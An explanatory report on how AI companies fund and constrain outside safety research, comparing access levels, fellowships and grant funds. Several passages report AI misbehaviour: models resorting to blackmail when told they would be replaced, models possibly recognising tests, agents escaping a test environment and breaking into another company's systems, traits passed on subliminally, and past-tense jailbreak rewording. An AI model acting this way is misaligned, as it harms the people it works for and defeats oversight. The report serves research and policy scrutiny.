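# Company-funded independent AI safety research: funding, access and autonomy

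## What outside safety researchers need from AI companies

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some researchers test whether a model can, for instance, help a novice work with dangerous pathogens, or whether it will lie to its users. Others build safeguards or try to work out what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable ("frontier") models, employ people to do this work, as do universities and nonprofits. Developers also sometimes pay for research by people outside the company.

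Company staff know the models best, but their employer stands to lose from bad news, so outside researchers are needed too. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point to asbestos companies, which were among the first to notice that the material damaged their workers' lungs, and to ExxonMobil, which had accurate forecasts of global warming in the late 1970s. Both kept quiet, and the scale of the harm became clear only as independent research accumulated over decades. Outsiders also bring methods that staff may not have tried. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that governments and customers will trust a safety claim more if an independent party has been able to check it. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that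 academics can have enough expertise to scrutinise even very large models.

Outside safety researchers depend on AI companies for access to the models they study. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those the public can use, so someone who studies a released model is studying something weaker than what the company already has. Outside researchers can't build a comparable model themselves, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if the growth continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Bengio and colleagues note that models anyone can download help research, but a finding about one of these may not hold for another company's closed model.

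### Money, access and permission to publish

A developer can offer an outside researcher money, access and permission to publish. Money covers salaries, grants, computing time and API credits, which are prepaid use of the developer's models. Access means use of the models and of whatever surrounds them. Permission to publish becomes an issue once the researcher has seen something the public has not, because developers tend to attach conditions to such access.

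Funding, access and autonomy often don't come together for outside safety researchers. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship pays outside researchers but gives them no internal access (use of unreleased models, weights, training data, logs, documents or staff). Embedded assessors, who belong to an outside organisation and work inside a developer for a time, see a great deal but publish under agreed terms. A graduate student who tests a released chatbot at their own expense has no obligations to the developer beyond its terms of use, but has the least access of these researchers.

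### The levels of access

The shallowest level of access is through an application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher send inputs to a released model over the internet and read its outputs. Specialists call this black-box access because the model's inner workings aren't visible. It is enough to test, for example, whether rewording a harmful request gets it past a model's refusals. Bengio and colleagues mention work in which putting the request in the past tense succeeded. Black-box access cannot show that no such wording exists, because no amount of sampling covers every possible input. Charnock and colleagues add that the filters around a commercial product can hide what the underlying model can do, and that limits on the number of queries may leave results statistically weak. Results are also hard to repeat when developers withdraw older models, a complaint that goes back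 at least to *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023).

With an extended API, the developer may also show the researcher a model's raw reasoning, the working text it produces on the way to an answer. It may supply a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse requests. Or it may allow fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that the researcher chooses. When a model does badly on a test of whether it could assist a cyberattack, its final answers may not show whether it is unable to do the task or declining to do it. The raw reasoning often shows which, and fine-tuning gives a better idea of the most the model could do if someone deliberately tried to bring out its abilities.

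White-box access lets a researcher use a model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training that make up the model, to observe its internal activity as it processes an input. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let outsiders run these analyses remotely. Researchers can then study, for example, whether a model's internal activity reveals lies that can't be detected from its words alone.

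In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors with different resources. Each auditor was a small neural network, or "probe", trained to carry out one task. The experiments varied how deep into the target model the probe had access, how many queries it could make and how large it was. In a test of lie detection on four language models, the crucial step was from seeing only the output to seeing the nearest internal layer, while extra queries and a larger probe helped modestly. On kinds of lie that were not in the probe's training data, a larger probe helped, but deeper access did not always. Access was decisive in another task, which was to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response or swapped in its response to a different input. Queries and probe size mattered more than access when the task was to estimate how differently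 a model treated two groups of people. These last two tasks used small classifiers trained for the study, so they were a long way from an audit of a commercial system. Still, the results suggest that spending more on queries and larger probes can make up for limited access on some questions but not on others.

Outside researchers also need training data and checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, and a series of them can show when a behaviour first appeared. The training data can help researchers find its source. For example, if a model knows too much about biological weapons, they could check whether it learned this from documents that a filter should have caught. This matters because, as Bengio and colleagues report, filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring such knowledge. An outsider who has only the finished model can see that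 the knowledge is there but has to guess when and how the model acquired it.

The deepest level of access is to internal documents and staff, and some questions can't be answered without it. One is how much AI is speeding up AI research inside a company, the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, could attempt to answer it because Anthropic gave it access to non-public evidence. Another is whether a company keeps its own safety commitments. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the people who make them.

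Few outside researchers get this much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) found that evaluators "rarely — if ever" received training data, raw reasoning or model internals. At least one organisation has since had more access. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and see the raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Evaluators also get little time. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the European Union's code of practice for such models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A week is enough to run existing tests and catch obvious problems, but designing a new test for a new model, and rerunning it when it breaks, takes longer.

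### Autonomy and the five channels of influence

A researcher may have plenty of access but little autonomy. Autonomy here means the freedom to choose the question and the method, draw the conclusion and publish it, and a developer can grant some of these freedoms while withholding others. Goyal and colleagues describe an investigation at OpenAI's offices after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days working through seven questions settled in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. These terms limited the researchers' choice of question and method and what they could publish, but nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI told them what to conclude.

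Sponsorship usually distorts research in this way. Dictating results outright is rare and risky, and a sponsor has at least five other ways to influence research.

Company funding can influence which topics researchers study. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) warns that a single company can shape a whole field's agenda by paying academics to work in particular directions, though it does not object to industry money that leaves academic freedom intact. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a sharper version, "industrial distraction", in which a company pays for sound research into some other cause of the harm its product does. Coca-Cola, for example, funded studies linking obesity to a sedentary life. An AI developer that paid generously for work on how criminals misuse chatbots, but never for work on its own release decisions, would be doing something similar,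 intentionally or not.

A sponsor can influence a field by choosing whom to fund, even if it never interferes with the research. When honest scientists disagree, it can fund the ones whose views or methods happen to suit it. Nobody changes their mind, but the funded scientists publish more, win promotion and go on to edit the journals. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". Their example is heart medicine, where drug companies backed only scientists whose methods tended to find anti-arrhythmic drugs safe and effective.

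The sponsor also holds the data or the model and decides what to share. Four laboratories are set to study teenagers' wellbeing with data from Meta, under an arrangement with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit. They are not allowed to request the specific content that the teenagers saw, although Meta's internal research appears to have tied harm to particular kinds of content. Even careful work by the laboratories will not detect harm of that kind.

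Control of publication includes the right to approve a paper, delay it, or redact information from it. A company can also publish some studies and withhold others. Facebook employees have published a study of a measure that seemed to reduce hate speech, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published research by the company on a measure that failed.

The fifth channel, self-censorship, requires no action from the sponsor. A researcher who hopes for another grant, or who needs an account to continue working, may soften a finding or drop a project without being asked. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that fear of losing API access may discourage some social media researchers from publishing work based on data they collected by other means. They have not measured this effect, which would be hard to do because there is no record of papers that were never written.

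Researchers may not notice that company funding influences them. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) gives the example of doctors, who assume that small gifts do not affect their behaviour, although they do. The evidence so far comes mostly from older industries, above all medicine, where manufacturer-funded studies routinely report better results for the product. Bak-Coleman and colleagues are also arguing a case, mostly against social media companies. Safety grants from AI developers do not necessarily all have the same effect, but they can influence research in much the same ways.

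### Why developers keep their systems closed

Some of developers' reasons for this secrecy are good. Access to a model's internals makes it easier to steal the model or reconstruct parts of it. Even the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word can reveal its size and aspects of its design. Access can also be misused. A helpful-only model would help an evaluator who wanted to attack a computer network, and a list of a safety filter's weak points is useful to anyone who wants to get around it. Opening up a system can also expose personal or sensitive information.

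Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of material too commercially sensitive to publish. An evaluator who works with several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Bengio and colleagues accept that developers can have legitimate reasons to say little about their training data, but observe that this can also hide bad practice, such as training on copyrighted or unlicensed material.

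Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably deal with most of the risk by using safeguards from other industries, such as on-site document rooms, accounts that expire, logs of who opened what, and nondisclosure agreements. They admit that these safeguards take staff time, and that some technical tools for sharing a model without exposing it are still too inefficient for large-scale use.

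A nondisclosure agreement, though, only postpones the developer's problem until publication. With deeper access, more of what a researcher learns is confidential, so the developer will want more say over the report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Another person with knowledge of past dealings said that what a company regards as its crucial secrets may be the same information a reader needs to judge the risk.

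In its study of research speed at Anthropic, METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell roughly where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence showed.

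## Paid fellowships without internal access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a fellowship that pays outside researchers for several months and gives them mentors and computing time. Fellows have no access to the company's internal systems, so their reports should contain no confidential material for it to remove. The company still has some influence over fellows, since its staff help choose their projects and may later offer them jobs.

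### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI (2026) announced its fellowship on 6 April as a pilot to support "independent safety and alignment research" and to develop new researchers. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The programme runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Each fellow receives a monthly stipend, computing resources and guidance from OpenAI mentors, and can work remotely or at Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, California. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce a substantial piece of research by the end, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models).

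OpenAI's priority areas include robustness, ethics, severe misuse and "agentic oversight", meaning the supervision of AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Fellows get API credits "and other resources as appropriate", but no access to internal systems. They could therefore test ways of supervising an agent built from a released model, but they could not check how well OpenAI supervises the agents its own staff use, because that would require the company's logs and probably its unreleased models.

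OpenAI did not give dollar amounts in its announcement. Scholars World, a website that advertises scholarships, lists terms that appear to come from the application form: $3,850 a week, up to about $15,000 a month for computing, a 40-hour week and help with visas. The fellowship lasts almost 21 weeks, so at these rates one fellow would cost up to about $150,000, with the stipend making up a little over half. The listing also names 16 potential mentors from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. Applicants who pass the earlier rounds have a live interview with one or more of them.

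Neither the announcement nor the Scholars World listing specifies who owns a fellow's results or whether OpenAI can review a paper before publication. Both terms matter a great deal for autonomy. If OpenAI owned a dataset, it could decide not to release it. A right of review might be harmless if it only gave the company, say, two weeks to point out errors, but it might also let the company hold a paper back indefinitely. OpenAI calls the research independent, but without knowing these terms, outsiders can't tell what would happen to a result the company disliked.

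OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July. It does not appear to have published their names, and no research from the programme seems to have come out by early December, a little past the halfway point. Fellows have until February to finish, so the lack of papers means little so far. The missing names matter slightly more, because readers who know who held a fellowship can take the funding into account when a paper appears.

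Some early criticism concerned the timing of the launch. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI posted the news on social media hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation into the company's retreat from safety work. In May 2024, OpenAI had closed its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Less than a year earlier, it had promised the team a fifth of the company's computing power over four years. It closed a second safety team in October 2024 and a third in February 2026.

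The timing is weak evidence of a motive, since a programme with a partner organisation and a list of mentors takes longer than a few hours to arrange. The closures are a more serious concern because fellows mostly can't replace staff who worked on safety inside the company. Employees on the closed teams could study an unreleased model and argue with colleagues about whether to release it, but fellows can't. OpenAI also gave no details of how fellows' findings would affect its product decisions, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* pointed out.

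### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic's fellowship is the older of the two. Anthropic planned a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025, and hoped each fellow would produce a paper as first or joint first author. It has since expanded the fellowship and shortened it to four months, and now counts more than 200 fellows. They mostly work with public APIs and open-source models, whose weights anyone can download.

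Anthropic's staff largely set the agenda. Projects have to fit the company's research priorities, and mentors "pitch" ideas to the fellows, who choose one and shape it together with the mentor. Fellows therefore have some say over the research question, within the options mentors offer, and more say over the method. When it launched the pilot, Anthropic said its earlier collaborations with outsiders had shown that supporting them could speed up progress "towards our AI safety priorities".

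Guidance from company mentors probably improves the research of fellows who are new to the field. Anthropic doesn't require a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning, and a newcomer working alone could easily spend four months on a question that experts consider settled or hopeless. Mentors also know what the company has tried in private, so they can steer fellows away from ideas that failed without explaining how they know. But a fellow can't always tell whether a mentor is unenthusiastic because the idea is bad, because the company has already tested it, or because the company doesn't want the answer published.

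The cost of a fellow is easy to estimate. In a posting for cohorts that started in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. Four months is about 17 weeks, so:

17 × $3,850 + 4 × $15,000 = $65,450 + $60,000 ≈ $125,000

This figure leaves out office space and the mentors' time, which may be the scarcest thing Anthropic provides. Two hundred fellows at this rate would cost about $25 million, a fraction of what it costs to develop one frontier model. Anthropic offers $4,615 a week to economics and policy fellows who start in January 2027. If safety fellows get the same, the cost of each will rise to about $138,000.

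Programmes that AI companies don't run tend to pay less. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists a stipend of $1,250 a week at MATS, the largest training programme for technical AI safety research, which also provides housing in Berkeley. Constellation's five-month Astra fellowship pays $8,400 a month, or a little under $2,000 a week. A fellow at OpenAI or Anthropic therefore earns about twice as much as one at Astra and three times as much as one at MATS, before counting MATS's housing. Experienced researchers can earn more through the MATS Residency, which offers $155,000 to $285,000 a year to people who pursue their own research agenda, but it takes at most 30 a year.

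cleverhack cites a May 2026 estimate that Anthropic's fellowship programme accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, compared with 3–10% at other selective full-time programmes. Anthropic can therefore choose among many capable people, and its preferences have some effect on who gets a start in the field.

Anthropic has given different figures for what its fellows go on to do. In its posting for the 2026 cohorts, it wrote that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received full-time job offers. On its current programme page, it gives lower figures for slightly different measures: over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts have joined the company. In its posting for January 2027, Anthropic explains that the 80% figure describes only "one of our earlier cohorts". On an older version of the programme page,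 it reported hiring over 40% of the first cohort, which would be about half a dozen people if that cohort was as small as planned.

The lower figures cover many more fellows, some of whom may still be writing up their results, so they are not a sign that the programme has got worse. Anthropic doesn't explain what happened to the work of the remaining third or so. Some projects will have failed, but the figures would look the same if the company had also talked a few fellows out of publishing. A public list of every project and how it ended would largely settle the matter.

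### Internal tools for other fellows

Anthropic runs other temporary programmes under different rules. Its STEM Fellows Program brings scientists and engineers into its San Francisco office for three months to measure and improve what its Claude models can do in their fields. A materials scientist might find that Claude reasons badly about phase stability, then build a set of tasks to correct the weakness. A job listing from autumn 2026, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, offers similar work to philosophers, economists, lawyers and others. They write hard test cases and design environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. In November Anthropic also invited applications for a Residency for senior technical people who want to move into AI safety work.

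| Programme | Pay | What participants can use | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | $3,850 a week | API credits, open-source models | Safety research |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | $3,850 a week in the 2026 cohorts | Mostly public APIs and open-source models | Safety research |
| Anthropic STEM Fellows | About $3,800 a week | Frontier Claude models, internal evaluation tools | Improving Claude in science and engineering |
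| Anthropic Conceptual Reasoning Fellows | $100,000–$167,000 for four months | Frontier Claude models, internal evaluation tools | Improving Claude's judgement in law, philosophy, policy and similar fields |
| Anthropic Residency | Equivalent of $350,000–$500,000 a year | Frontier models, a computing budget | Problems that Anthropic researchers outline |

Anthropic evidently can let temporary outsiders use some of its internal tools, so security is unlikely to be the only reason it withholds them from safety fellows. But the contrast supports only limited conclusions, because evaluation tools are software for running tests on a model, which is very different from weights, training data or internal documents. The "frontier Claude models" may be ones that any customer can use. The Residency, whose purpose is safety, also provides frontier models, so Anthropic does not reserve all such access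 for people who improve its product.

The difference in access more likely reflects where the results go. STEM fellows make tests and training material for Anthropic itself, so the company risks little by showing them how it evaluates models. Safety fellows aim to publish, and if they relied on internal tools, Anthropic would have a reason to check their papers for secrets. Safety fellows can also work from home in three countries, which gives the company less control over how they use its software.

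Even so, the arrangement has a drawback for safety research. A safety fellow who wanted to find out whether Claude behaves differently in Anthropic's own tests than elsewhere would need much the same tools that the materials scientist gets.

### Subliminal learning

Two of the projects Anthropic advertises give some idea of how much fellows can do with public access. The first is on subliminal learning, in which one AI model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to that trait. Fellows Alex Cloud and Minh Le did the work with several colleagues and mentors.

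In the experiment, as Anthropic describes it, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of owls, writes sequences of numbers that never mention owls. A "student" model trained on these numbers comes to prefer owls too. The same thing happens when the teacher is misaligned, meaning disposed to behave in harmful ways. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reported that models can pick up violent tendencies in this way from training data that never mentions violence. Rigorous filtering of the data did not stop the effect. It occurred only when teacher and student shared a base model, the starting point from which developers make more specialised versions.

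This matters because developers often train new models partly on text that other models wrote. If number sequences that look harmless can pass on a bad trait, developers won't catch it by reading the text and removing anything suspicious.

Public access was enough for a finding of this kind, since the essential steps are to train a model, collect its output and train another model on it. Other outsiders can also build on the work. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, produced a similar effect without a teacher model. They took nearly 20,000 prompts that asked a model to continue a list of numbers, and filled in the answers with random numbers from 0 to 999. After training a model on all of them, they estimated how far each number would push it towards naming a particular animal, such as the elephant, as its favourite. They then retrained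 the original model on the same lists without letting it learn from the numbers that pushed the wrong way. This changed the animal that the model named.

The numbers that worked best differed between models, even those trained with the same recipe but from different random starting values. This fits the fellows' finding that teacher and student need a common base. Long and Paulo call their results preliminary and are unsure why the method works. Their calculation requires access to the model's internals, which anyone can get with an open-source model.

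Neither project could establish whether traits have spread in this way between commercial models. To find out, a researcher would need to know which models share a base and which ones generated training data for others. Access to checkpoints would also help. Only the developers have this information and the checkpoints, so although the fellows showed that the danger exists, companies have to look for it in their own products.

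### Agentic misalignment

In the second project, fellows tested 16 frontier models from several developers in simulated companies. Each model could send emails on its own and read sensitive information. The fellows then created a conflict between the model and the company, for example by giving the model information that the company was about to replace it, or a goal that conflicted with the company's. Anthropic reports that models "across labs", including its own, resorted to harmful behaviour such as blackmail.

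This test, too, requires only public access. The fellows wrote the scenario, supplied the emails and watched what the model did. An Anthropic fellow was unlikely to have more than public access to the other companies' models, and a fair comparison of 16 models has to treat them all the same way. Internal access to Claude would have added little to the comparison, though it might have helped explain Claude's results.

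The study's artificial setting limits what it can show. A model that blackmails a fictional manager might not do so in a real office, and one that behaves well might have recognized that it was being tested. Records of how customers use these models would help with the first problem, and access to the models' internal activity might help with the second. Tests of unreleased models could show whether the next generation is better or worse. An outside fellow has none of these, at least for closed models, so the experiment shows what models can do under pressure but not how often they do it.

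### How unwelcome were the results?

One result cast doubt on a common safety measure, and the other found that leading models would commit blackmail in some circumstances. Anthropic uses both to advertise the programme, though neither was good news for a company that sells AI models. This is fair evidence that it lets fellows publish alarming findings about how AI models behave.

Publishing these findings is weaker evidence of independence than it may appear. They applied to the whole industry, so they did not put Anthropic at a disadvantage against its competitors. They may even have helped Anthropic, because it presents itself as taking the risks of AI seriously, and evidence that the risks are real makes that position look wiser. A paper showing that Claude was much more dangerous than its rivals, or that Anthropic had broken one of its own safety commitments, would be a much harder test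 of independence.

None of the five projects that Anthropic describes in any detail on its programme page is of that kind. Besides the two above, one produced AI agents that found security flaws worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). Another led to free software for tracing the steps by which a model reaches an answer. A third developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules, after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic made this method a key part of its own models' safeguards, so this useful safety work also directly benefits the sponsor. The company chose these examples, and more critical papers may exist among the many it doesn't describe.

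### Jobs, mentors and the freedom to publish

Having no internal access gives fellows some freedom. Anthropic was able to redact METR's evidence on the speed of its research because METR had learned it in confidence. It would have no such grounds for redacting a paper about number sequences and open-source models. Other people can also repeat experiments on public models, so readers don't have to take the fellow's or the sponsor's word for the results. A fellow who falls out with the company still has the knowledge needed to finish the project elsewhere, although they would lose the money and computing time, and the usage rules of any API account would still apply.

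Fellows' contracts, which aren't public, could take away some of this freedom. Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings don't mention ownership of results or review before publication. Mentors are employees with access to confidential information, and a fellow who talks to them every week may learn some of it. When mentors are also co-authors, the company has a reason to review the paper before it appears. The review might be quick and harmless, but a fellow who had worked alone would not have to go through it.

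The prospect of a job probably influences fellows more than any contract does. More than a third of past fellows have joined Anthropic. Anthropic's posting for the 2026 cohorts listed interest in a full-time role at the company as one sign that an applicant might be a good fit. The company guaranteed no offers but said that strong performance during the fellowship might show that someone would do well there. The programme therefore tends to attract people who hope to work for the sponsor, whose employees then guide them for four months. What Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial selection" can work this way.

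OpenAI puts less emphasis on recruiting fellows. The requirements that Scholars World lists include enthusiasm about moving into full-time safety research, in almost the same words that Anthropic uses, but don't mention interest in a job at OpenAI. Fellows will still know that their mentors work for one of the largest employers in a small field. OpenAI's help with visas also ties fellows from abroad to the company.

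*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is a small example of how a coming job can influence a writer. Joe Carlsmith, who was not a fellow, worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and wrote the essay about two weeks before starting at Anthropic. Part of it discusses whether people who worry about AI safety should work for AI companies. Carlsmith told readers that he had shown the essay to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it. Nothing suggests that either asked for changes, and many people would consider sharing the draft ordinary courtesy. But a writer with no job waiting at Anthropic would have had much less reason to share it with the company beforehand.

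This influence also reaches fellowships that companies don't run. Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Their employers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as METR and government institutes in the United States and Britain. An Astra fellow who wants to stay in the field therefore has reason to stay on good terms with the companies, but doesn't work for one of them during the fellowship. Constellation also has close ties to both developers, since it handles applications for Anthropic's programme and provides desks for OpenAI's fellows.

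When Anthropic hires a fellow, outside research loses that person, often just after months of expensive training. The fellow gains the internal access that the fellowship withheld, and may do more good at the company than before. Most fellows aren't hired, though, and some of them would probably never have entered the field without the company's money.

The hope of a job probably distorts research on some subjects more than others. A company's safety staff want to know how models fail, so a fellow who discovers a new kind of failure may well improve their chances of being hired. A paper criticizing the conduct of Anthropic or OpenAI, for example by arguing that its sponsor released a model too early, seems unlikely to help the fellow and could hurt them. It would also be hard to write, because most of the evidence is in internal records.

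## Who chooses the projects when companies pay into grant funds

A developer that runs its own fellowship helps choose the fellows and their projects. It can give up some of this control by paying into a grant fund where someone else decides which researchers get the money. OpenAI has put money into three grant funds since 2023. It ran the first itself, an industry body set up the second, and a British government institute runs the third. None of the three offered grantees internal access, so they differ mainly in who decides which research questions get funded.

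### A fund that OpenAI ran itself

OpenAI launched the $10 million *Superalignment Fast Grants* programme in December 2023 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. It supported research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. At the time, developers relied heavily on training models to give answers like those that people had rated highly. OpenAI argued that this might no longer be enough once models produce work that nobody can properly judge, such as a million lines of very complicated code.

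Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. The deadline was 18 February 2024, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of that date.

Once researchers had a grant, they apparently had a good deal of autonomy. OpenAI asked them for a short email every three months and expected them to publish their results or otherwise make them public. It also hoped to pay the students their computing money directly, so that their universities would not decide how to use it.

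OpenAI had much more control over who won. Researchers applied directly to the company, and its announcement mentioned no outside judges. The research it most wanted was close to what its superalignment team was already doing. One topic was weak-to-strong generalisation, or what a very capable model learns from a less capable supervisor. Another was using AI systems to help people judge the output of other AI systems. These were reasonable priorities, and the list was open-ended, but someone who wanted to study whether OpenAI released its models too early would have had to ask OpenAI to fund the work.

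At least half of the $10 million for OpenAI's Fast Grants may have come from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum claimed this, without giving a source, under the post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*. If the claim is right, OpenAI directed $10 million of research but paid $5 million or less of it.

OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024, about two months after applicants were due to hear the result. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the team and contributed to the grant announcement, left the company that month. A student on a one-year fellowship would still have had most of the year left. The team's closure did not necessarily affect the money, but OpenAI had also promised grantees an online workspace shared with its researchers, planned office hours for them, and hoped to continue the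 student fellowships after the first year. All of this required staff with the time and authority to do it.

A company's internal politics can affect a grant fund it runs even if nobody interferes with individual grants. An outside administrator should reduce this risk, as long as the administrator itself stays in operation.

### The AI Safety Fund and its change of manager

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In October of that year the Forum launched the *AI Safety Fund*, which has raised more than $10 million from the four companies and from philanthropic backers such as Schmidt Sciences and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute agreed to run the fund independently, but said in *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) that it would draw on the technical expertise of the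 Forum's members.

The fund has made two rounds of grants. The first, in April 2024, went to researchers the fund had approached, to develop new ways of testing the capabilities and risks of frontier models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. For the second, the fund published open calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and other media).

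The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. The projects the fund wanted included "uplift studies", which measure how much difference an AI model makes by having some people attempt a task with its help and others without it. Applicants had to plan how other researchers would check their findings, and had to make the results openly accessible unless that would be dangerous.

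In the same call, the fund described itself as "independent of its funders" and promised that applicants would not be ruled out for holding critical views of them. It also had a conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI made no comparable promise when it announced its Fast Grants. Outsiders can't easily check whether the fund kept its promise, because they can't see the applications it rejected.

The Forum's December 2025 *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. They received more than $5 million in total, an average of over $450,000 each. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is assessing the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity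 work with and without AI tools.

Judging by their titles, none of the 11 projects examines a particular funder's conduct, such as whether it kept its safety commitments. But much of the research concerns harm that the funders' own products might do, and a company is unlikely to welcome a finding that its model makes hackers more dangerous. The fund's choice of topics therefore doesn't look like industrial distraction of the kind Coca-Cola paid for.

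A more serious restriction is that projects had to study deployed models, the versions already in use. Apollo Research, for example, won money to build "black box" monitors for scheming, which is when an AI system pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. The project fits the rule, but it won't show whether the agents a developer uses internally are scheming. The administrator may have set the rule because it couldn't promise access to undeployed models, but the four companies that paid for the fund controlled that access and could have offered some along with the money.

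Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund after the January deadline for cybersecurity proposals but before the winners were announced in December. The Forum described a "rigorous review process" but did not specify who made the final choice. Meridian's reviewers may have finished before the handover, or the Forum may have decided some or all of the grants.

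The change matters because the companies that financed the fund now oversee the organisation that manages it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, representatives of the member companies make up its operating board, and the companies' fees pay for its work. The Forum may well run the fund as fairly as Meridian did, and no grantee appears to have complained. But the fund lost its independent administrator because Meridian went out of business, without anyone having to argue that the companies should have more control.

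The Frontier Model Forum plans to use the remaining money for "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent obstacles to progress in safety and security. Probably less than half of the original sum is left, since the second round alone cost more than $5 million. Narrow projects can be useful. SecureBio, for example, developed the Virology Capabilities Test through the fund (Frontier Model Forum, *Latest from the FMF*, June 2025). The test addresses whether frontier models could help malicious people with dangerous virology, which developers and regulators both need to know. But a narrower call for proposals lets its writer, rather than the applicant, decide more of the research question. If the companies' own representatives oversee that choice, the fund could gradually become a way to commission tests the companies need.

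### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The fund started with about £15 million from governments, philanthropists and companies including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. In February 2026, the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the total had passed £27 million. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of this, or about a fifth.

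Grants are typically worth between £50,000 and £1 million. Grantees may also get computing time and regular advice from a researcher at the institute. Commercial firms can receive investment in return for shares.

For the first round, applicants submitted a short expression of interest, describing the problem they wanted to solve in up to 500 words. The institute received more than 800 from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, likely practical use and the team's ability to deliver, and shortlisted 101.

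Each shortlisted team then spent several weeks improving its proposal with a "research sponsor" from the institute, who could comment on anything from the method to the budget. The sponsors took no part in the final assessment, because people who have helped to write a proposal tend to argue for it. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding. That was about 7.5% of all applicants and almost 60% of those shortlisted.

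In the first stage, UK AISI's own staff reviewed the short applications and picked 101, about one in eight. The plan was for funders to score projects separately only in the second stage, so a funder that wanted to favour certain projects could have done so only among those 101.

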